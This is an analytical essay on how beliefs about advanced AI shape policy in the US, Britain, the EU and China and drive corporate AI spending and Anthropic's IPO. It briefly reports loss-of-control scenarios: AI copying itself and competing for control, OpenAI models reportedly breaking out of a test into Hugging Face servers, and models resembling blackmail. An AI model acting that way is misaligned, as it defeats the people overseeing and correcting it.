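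On the home page of SI.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win. It says whoever builds the largest SI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. It made almost the same claim in the AI Action Plan in July 2025, but about "AI" rather than "SI". The winner of this race would be the country whose chips, models and standards the rest of the world uses. That is much closer to Sacks's picture of AI than to a race to build a machine that outthinks everyone.

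### An agreement to self-police

On the day he signed the order, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". CBS News describes the standards as voluntary in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

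Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President Vance, who had very probably read *AI 2027* the year before, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

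The warnings seem to have had an effect, since Trump probably would not have gathered these executives to sign a safety agreement if nobody had been alarmed. But the companies had asked for a slower pace, outside audits and international coordination, and the accord gave them only a version of the audits, with no means of enforcement. Amodei's plan and the recent security failures probably prompted the government to act in September, but its long-standing dislike of regulation better explains why it chose such a mild measure.

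### Expecting powerful AI and rejecting the danger

Trump seems to expect AI to be very important. He thinks it will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and he wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, wins". His reaction is a good reason to doubt that officials will become cautious once they understand how powerful AI will be, as people who worry about AI sometimes assume.

One explanation, from Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), is that officials who treat American technological leadership as a matter of national security can describe any slowdown as a danger in itself. That danger adds to the cost of precautions and so raises the earlier threshold for taking them (cost divided by the loss prevented), which is why a belief in more powerful AI might not change these officials' minds.

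Suppose an official values the loss from an AI catastrophe at 1,000 units and the loss from China winning the race at 500. A slowdown by the United States alone would prevent the catastrophe but make a Chinese victory 10 percentage points more likely, an expected loss of 50 units. The official should therefore support the slowdown only if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 5%. If the official then decides that AI will be twice as powerful, and that both losses are therefore twice as large, the expected loss from the slowdown rises to 100 units and the loss from a catastrophe to 2,000, so the threshold is still 5%.

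If China slowed down too, and the remaining risk of cheating made a Chinese victory only 2 percentage points more likely, the expected loss in the original example would fall to 10 units and the threshold for accepting a slowdown would fall to 1%. An official who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% would reject the first slowdown but accept the joint one, without changing that estimate.

Trump's behaviour in November fits this pattern to some extent. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a collection of his statements by the blogger jacquesthibs, also quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Someone who believed the danger was a hoax would have no reason to negotiate about it. According to Reuters, the two governments had already been planning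 lower-level talks on AI risks for mid-September, around the time Trump was posting about a conspiracy.

Other explanations are possible. Trump may have become more worried after a difficult autumn for AI security, or he may have wanted an agreement to announce at the end of a summit. His September posts may have been mostly an attack on Amodei and the opponents of data centres, in which case they were poor evidence of what he believed.

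The agreement is too vague to settle the matter. China's short account of the meeting added little detail. The most specific point came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Both countries could keep that promise without slowing the training of their next models.

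## Have such beliefs changed policy in Britain, the European Union and China?

Warnings about advanced AI were a large part of why Britain changed its AI policy within a few months in 2023. A similar effect is harder to find in the European Union or China, although leaders in both have made striking statements about AI's future.

### Britain's change of course in 2023

On 29 March 2023, the British government published a white paper (a formal policy proposal) on regulating AI. Existing regulators would apply a few general principles in their own fields, and no new law was planned. The paper mentioned existential risk only in passing, as a high-impact but low-probability risk. By early November the government had put £100 million into testing the most advanced models, hosted an international summit on their dangers at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute.

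AI companies did much of the persuading. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how Henry de Zoete, who had worked with OpenAI's Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, became an adviser in Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told the cabinet secretary, Simon Case, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a convincing voice deepfake. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human existence, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister about what a superintelligence might persuade people to do.

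The dates don't quite fit the idea that these warnings simply changed Sunak's mind. Altman's demonstration probably came before the white paper, which still took a relaxed approach. When ministers announced the £100 million taskforce in April, they presented it largely as a way to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI.

The emphasis on danger is clearer from late May, when Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei came to Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to promise the taskforce access to new models before release. The declaration became public only on 30 May, a few days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's two informants merged separate conversations. He announced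 the summit in June, when policymakers were panicking over the declaration, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

So the warnings probably changed what the taskforce was for, and did less to win it the money.

Sunak had other reasons to take up safety. Britain's one globally important AI company, DeepMind, belonged to Google, but a country without its own leading models could still host the discussion about them. He told a technology conference that June that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". But he also took steps that a politician seeking only prestige might have avoided. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Similar words appeared in the summit's conclusions. Nick Clegg,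 then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained to officials that they were putting people off AI.

The companies' promises were vague and remained voluntary. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the trained parameters that would have let them examine a model much more deeply. The companies refused, and the officials settled for testing through a chat interface. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, likewise found few details about the early access that Sunak announced at Bletchley.

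### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a retreat and noted that Britain had signed an agreement with Anthropic on public services at the same time. The institute gave up some subjects, including bias and free speech, but it kept testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, the dangers that had worried Sunak. In 2026, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess it, according to CEPA, a think tank. It published its evaluation within a week.

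The bigger change was in what ministers hoped AI would do for them. Dunn describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on the existential threat, presented AI as a way to grow the economy and make the state more productive. Ministers had spent months struggling with budget cuts. Case remembered them thinking, "This is the way out of this problem." The following year, the technology secretary spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot" for the public sector.

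Hassabis's presentation probably strengthened the cabinet's enthusiasm for AI rather than created it, since Starmer's government had commissioned its AI Opportunities Action Plan from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford in July, four months before the meeting. Ministers could be enthusiastic and still believe in the dangers. They kept the institute, but general regulation became less likely. A lobbyist for a large technology company told Dunn in the summer of 2025 that any meaningful AI law was a long way off.

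### A forecast from Brussels

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (The National, 2025). The longer extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* shows that she was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly to events, since nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

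The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission what the forecast was based on. About three months later, according to L'Indipendente (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

On 10 November the council published an open letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They also wanted the Commission to examine the marketing claims made for AI products and seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The scientists called the three executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání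 (4)*, 2025). The letter had more than 200 signatures within a week.

The scientists were right to be uneasy about the sources, since three of the four people sell AI or the chips it runs on. The fourth, Bengio, doesn't, but in 2023 he had given a range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, which is longer than "next year". The forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" is too vague for anyone to score. Still, the AI proofs of autumn 2026 have made it look a good deal better than it did when the letter came out, so the Commission may have been roughly right, though on poor grounds.

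Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the critics, argue that such speculation had already influenced policy. They cite the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to "unlock a leap" in capabilities and includes funding for very large computing centres. The plan dates from April 2025, before the speech, so the speech can't have caused it, though the same belief could lie behind both. The Commission had also called for a more flexible budget in February, so von der Leyen was using her forecast as a vivid argument for a change she already wanted.

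### Why did the EU delay parts of the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both AI models and their uses. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Separate, heavier duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

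A belief in rapid progress does not appear to have driven this decision. Such a belief should have affected the rules for the most powerful models. Officials who expected something close to human reasoning within a year might have tightened those rules out of fear, or relaxed them to help European developers catch up. But the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, less than three months after von der Leyen's speech, and the November proposal left most of them unchanged. The Commission wanted to delay the rules for uses such as recruitment software, where the timing of AGI makes little difference.

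Competitiveness explains the choice better. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman refused, but the Commission proposed its own delay four months later. In February 2025 it had already given way on another AI law, when it announced that it planned to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. That came just after US Vice President Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President*. Siemens, the German engineering group, later helped secure a rollback of the AI rules. Weeks afterwards the Commission made the company's chairman an adviser on industrial AI, according to the news story *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers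 conflict-of-interest criticism*.

Another explanation is that the standards for how companies should comply were late. The Commission might have hesitated to enforce the duties without them even if it had not cared about competitiveness.

Worry about competitiveness does depend on a belief that AI is important. In June 2026, after the US authorities had made Anthropic block access to its latest models, von der Leyen told G7 leaders that Europeans should be able to use "the best AI models" safely (Hürriyet Daily News). In August she promoted financial reforms that she thought could unlock €470 billion of investment (The National, 2026). To hold either position, she must think AI will matter a great deal to the economy, but she doesn't need a view on when.

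### What Chinese leaders are planning for

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 to bring AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan's targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials have followed this up with work on international standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the 78 cover particular applications, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS who introduces Di Dongsheng's essay *China's AI Strategy*, thinks the leadership has so far preferred practical adoption to the pursuit of superintelligence.

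Some Chinese companies talk more ambitiously. Alibaba announced superintelligence as a goal in 2025, though Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". By November 2026 the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. All this is weak evidence of what the government expects.

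China's government has, however, been planning for the possibility that AI escapes control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how this planning developed. In September 2024 the cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework that included the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, an expanded version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies told developers to make sure they could detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Two months later, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

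The September 2025 framework came out less than three weeks after AI Plus. Chinese officials evidently think they can spread AI as widely as possible while also preparing for the possibility that it escapes human control.

China's leaders seem to worry more about social stability and the Party's control than about superintelligence. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Chen's greatest concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence campaigns could damage, and he didn't mention human extinction. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) treats the Party's need to preserve its control as inseparable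 from China's AI race. On this view, "human control" largely means control by the Party, and leaders could want it without believing anything in particular about superintelligence.

There is little public sign that the Chinese state is also trying to build superintelligence first. Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download, and the government would probably have stopped this if it expected such models to decide the contest with America. This evidence is only suggestive, because China is behind and short of chips under American export controls, and may gain more from winning users than from secrecy. Outsiders also might not know about a secret programme.

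On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of China's state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. This was not clearly a response to the year's alarms, because the State Council had listed a draft AI law in its work plan as early as 2023. The justice minister had also promised that spring to accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China still has no national AI law. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, which are meant as much to help the industry as to restrain it.

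### How much does an essay in *Qiushi* reveal?

The most alarming Chinese statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. In an essay on global AI governance, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of slipping free of human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and might even threaten human survival. (Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.)

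Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. It may be a sign of leaders' beliefs, since it continues a trend in official documents and the journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). People's Daily had already discussed superintelligence in January, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that such debates can shape Chinese policy and do not just echo decisions from the top.

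Other readers think the essay gives the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy. The warning takes up one sentence, after a list of other risks: deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. The author doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and proposes that countries first cooperate on uncontroversial matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Much of the essay criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has set up in Shanghai. That argument is easier to make if AI poses a danger that no country can handle alone. The essay also came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump to discuss AI and other matters.

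The second reading is safer for now. The essay shows that a writer in the Party's leading journal is allowed to describe AI as a possible threat to human survival, which is new. It is weak evidence that Xi believes this, because his own words in July were much milder and carry more authority. Similar language in a draft law, or a requirement that Chinese developers stop training when a model fails a safety test, would be far better evidence.

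### How closely did decisions follow beliefs?

| | Change in stated belief | Next decision that might reflect it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sunak raises extreme risks with the lab heads, late May 2023 | He announces the safety summit, June 2023 | About two weeks |
| European Union | Von der Leyen expects near-human reasoning within a year, May 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules, November 2025 | Six months |
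| China | Regulators describe a loss-of-control scenario, September 2024 | Regulators issue guidelines for AI agents, May 2026 | Twenty months |

The link between belief and policy is strongest in Britain, where decisions followed soonest and also matched the belief in content, since a government worried about advanced models would want to test them. China comes second. Its guidelines for agents took longer to follow, but they address a small part of the danger that its regulators had described. The EU's delay came six months after von der Leyen's forecast, a shorter gap than the one between China's framework and its guidelines, but it had so little to do with the forecast that the timing is almost no evidence of influence.

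The gaps also reflect how hard each decision was to make. Sunak could invite people to a summit and pay researchers to test models without a new law, whereas changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. For China, it is also unclear when the gap began. Officials may have worried for years about losing control of AI before they allowed anyone to publish that concern, or the 2024 framework may have been the work of a few specialists whom the leadership had barely noticed.

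## How do beliefs about AI drive the money spent on it?

Companies and their investors put far more money into AI than governments do, and they can commit it without passing a law. The largest part is spending on lasting assets (capital expenditure), mainly data centres, chips and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four American companies plan to spend on all their capital projects in 2026.

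| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers, so the cut doesn't indicate how confident it is in AI.

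Revenue from AI is harder to count, because cloud companies mix it with other sales. Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI, and it took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the four companies spent over $515 billion. That comparison overstates the gap, because Anthropic is only one seller of AI and a data centre earns money for years. If the new equipment lasts six years on average, the 2026 purchases will cost the four companies roughly $120 billion a year. Anthropic's computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $22 billion a year. Even if all of that went to these four companies, it would cover less than a fifth of their yearly cost. The rest has to come from OpenAI, other cloud customers, and the companies' own advertising and software. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong cloud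 growth at both companies in October.

### Whose belief releases the money?

At the big technology companies, a few executives can act on their own forecasts about AI because existing businesses supply most of the cash. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he doesn't have to persuade other shareholders.

A start-up has to persuade outsiders to fund it, and the more optimistic they are about its future, the less of the company it has to sell to raise a given sum. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors got about 7% of the company. In February, when investors valued it at $380 billion, the same sum would have bought about 17%. Investor optimism therefore lowers a lab's cost of funding an expensive plan.

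Lenders think differently because they earn only their interest, however well AI turns out. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion in financing for a data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, took 80% of the project, and Meta agreed to lease the site and to guarantee part of its value if Meta leaves. A lender to this project needs to believe that Meta will pay its bills, but can be indifferent to whether AGI arrives.

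State funds have political motives as well as financial ones. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's February round, and Abu Dhabi's MGX joined the round and also backed OpenAI's Stargate project. In a July 2025 message to staff, which WIRED obtained, Dario Amodei wrote that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. The message is better evidence than most because it was private and didn't flatter its writer. It suggests that Anthropic accepted investors it would otherwise have avoided because of how much computing power it believed it would need to stay at the frontier.

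### What did Anthropic tell the people buying its shares?

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns an AI business, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and OpenAI may do so next year, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Anthropic (2026) announced that 1.127 billion shares were sold at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Some reports, such as Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), gave a lower total because they left out the 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

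Demand was stronger than Anthropic had expected earlier that month, when it estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. But the offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, less than the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) had anticipated in October.

Buying Anthropic shares at $83, which values the company at $1.5 trillion, requires believing that its revenue will grow very quickly. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 10% a year and expects Anthropic in five years to resemble a mature technology company, worth 25 times its annual profit and keeping a quarter of its revenue as profit. Ignoring any new shares, Anthropic would then need to be worth $2.4 trillion, which means an annual profit of $97 billion and revenue of about $390 billion. To get there from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion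 a year, revenue would have to grow by about 42% annually. That is a lot to expect for five years, but a very useful product could achieve it without superintelligence. At this price, the blogger John Gruber therefore seems wrong to argue in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) that the offering makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence.

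The prospectus that a company must give to buyers of its shares doesn't have to include a revenue forecast. American law requires it to describe the main risks and trends that managers already know about. In 1995 Congress protected listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore have good reason to cut predictions and add warnings.

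*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that behave in ways resembling blackmail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also warns that if it overestimates demand, it would be left paying for expensive capacity it can't use.

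Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier, and the number of business customers paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. In a draft of its IPO prospectus that Reuters saw, the company predicted that AI would transform the economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*).

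The most hopeful and most worrying parts of Anthropic's S-1 both depend on the belief that AI will increasingly build its own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this as the core of the business plan, since Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't achieve it. According to the news digest *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a video for investors said that Claude would eventually find ways to save computing power entirely by itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the risk section's warning that the same process could let AI progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

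Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it greatly understates the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions fit, because the list of dangers is exceptionally long but its legal language gives a buyer little idea of how likely Anthropic thinks they are. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even a buyer who accepts that estimate has little reason to prefer other shares, because extinction would make those worthless too.

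Investors' optimism also increased Anthropic's reported losses. The company reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came mainly from notes that convert into shares, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). As the company's value rose, so did the value of its debt to the noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Its operations earned $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third, when it bought about $5 billion of short-term computing power.

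The seven founders sold shares worth nearly $2 billion, between 1% and 2% of their stake. The whole stake was worth about $140 billion, since the 80% they had pledged to give away was worth $112 billion at the offering price. If they had privately expected a crash, they might have tried to sell more, although a large sale by founders would have alarmed the buyers.

### "The risk of underinvesting"

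Executives usually defend their AI budgets by arguing that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent Alphabet, told analysts on 23 July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", because Google could use any surplus data centres for its other products. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence arrived early, he argued, Meta would then be out of position for the most important technology in history.

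This is the earlier break-even calculation applied to a case where staying out would mean a large loss. Google and Meta, unlike Anthropic, could survive building too much, but the argument also depends on having another use for the surplus. Zuckerberg told analysts on 29 October 2025 that Meta could use spare capacity in its existing business or stop building for a while. Unlike Google, Meta had no large cloud business through which to rent it out. Meta's shares fell 11% the next day, which suggests that investors found the argument less convincing from Meta than from Google.

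The argument may be sound for each company and still lead them to build too much overall. Suppose four companies each spend $180 billion for an equal chance at a market that will be worth $500 billion to a single winner, and any company that stays out will lose an existing business worth $100 billion. Each company that spends can expect to win $125 billion on average, for a net loss of $55 billion, so spending is better than staying out. But together they spend $720 billion on a $500 billion prize, and all four would be better off if none of them built anything.

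All four companies in this example know that the spending will lose money on average, so no one in it has an inflated view of AI. Rivalry, one of the explanations other than belief that Sarma and colleagues raise, could therefore account for very large sums by itself.

Their other alternative explanation, that the companies lack better uses for their cash, is weaker. Apple had plenty of cash too, and in its 2025 financial year it spent about $13 billion on capital projects and about $90 billion on buying back its own shares. A company that doubts the returns from data centres can therefore return the money to shareholders. The recent borrowing is also evidence against this explanation, because a company that merely had spare cash wouldn't need to borrow. So the spending probably does reflect a belief that AI will matter enormously to these businesses, but it doesn't show that executives expect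 AGI, or when they expect it. A Google executive who expects AI only to replace the search engine would still have enough reason to build data centres.

### An essay that became a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a clearer example of beliefs driving investment because he had no existing business to defend. He was a researcher at OpenAI until it dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the race to build it would require enormous quantities of chips and electricity. He then started an investment fund with the same name. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

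The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned about 6%. Its strategy was to invest in chip, infrastructure and power companies that would benefit from AI, along with a few start-ups including Anthropic, and to make smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind.

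Public filings show only part of the fund's holdings and none of its returns. Large American investment managers must list their US-traded shares and options every quarter, but not their bets against individual shares or their private investments. They report an option at the full value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the fund paid for it. The fund's filing for the end of 2025 listed about $5.5 billion of positions. The largest was in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power a data centre without a grid connection. Others included Intel, the computing company CoreWeave, and Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had turned to hosting AI hardware.

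Aschenbrenner's essay came before his fund, and the fund's holdings match the essay's argument about chips and power, so his beliefs about AI very probably guided the investments. He also had ordinary reasons to start a fund, because managers usually keep a share of the gains on other people's money, and a famous essay helps attract that money.

The fund's gains are poor evidence that AGI is near. A fuel cell maker benefits when companies build data centres, whether or not those data centres ever produce AGI, so the fund was largely a bet on how much other believers in AGI would spend. Aschenbrenner predicted that spending well. His essay projected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and the four companies above now plan to spend more than that by themselves, although not all of it on AI.

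### What happened when AI suddenly looked cheap

In January 2025 investors briefly concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled the best American reasoning models then available. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, had put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

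Many investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could build a leading model for a few million dollars, American companies had ordered too many chips. On 27 January, after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

Part of this was a mistake about what DeepSeek had measured. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and left out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so it wasn't comparable to the entire budget of an American lab. Investors also seem to have reacted when the story became famous rather than when the information came out, since the V3 report had already been public for a month and R1 for a week.

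Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, answered with the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the cost of an AI task falls to a tenth and people then run twenty times as many tasks, total spending doubles, but if they run only five times as many, it halves. Whether cheaper AI is bad for chip makers therefore depends on how much demand grows, which nobody could have learned from DeepSeek's report.

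Spending rose after the DeepSeek shock. Alphabet announced a 2025 budget of $75 billion on 4 February, and Amazon announced one of about $100 billion two days later. Companies had probably settled these budgets before the shock, so later increases are better evidence of how they responded to it. Alphabet raised its plan to $85 billion in July and to at least $91 billion in October, when its managers had had nine months to think about DeepSeek. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four big companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of what they plan for 2026. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025.

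The episode suggests that executives cannot have been planning to reach a fixed level of AI and then stop, because they would have cut their budgets once that level became cheaper. They may have believed, with Nadella, that demand would grow faster than costs fell, or that better methods would let them build something much more powerful with the same chips. But they may also have kept building because their rivals did. The spending record fits any of these explanations, so it cannot establish whether beliefs about AI drove the spending.

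### Is it a bubble?

A bubble exists when prices are higher than any reasonable estimate of future profits could justify. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that valuations looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared valuations to those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

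People who expect a great deal from AI can share this worry. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Pichai told the BBC that November that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including his own, would be immune if the bubble burst. The railway manias are a precedent. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus to those manias, in which many shareholders lost their money on lines that went on carrying passengers for generations.

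A more specific worry is that AI companies are financing one another's sales. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google and $44.9 billion from Microsoft over the coming years. When a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's product, the supplier's revenue grows without anyone else paying for AI. Ortutay notes that Anthropic also depends on a small number of customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, which also sell it computing power. Two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026).

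The best reply is that customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue was about $3.4 billion in the second half of 2025, when the Bank of England and the IMF gave their first warnings, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anyone who thought in 2025 that nobody would pay much for AI was wrong. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about twice what it spent on computing, so customers, not investors, were covering that bill. A few circular deals are also unlikely to account for 11,900 large business accounts.

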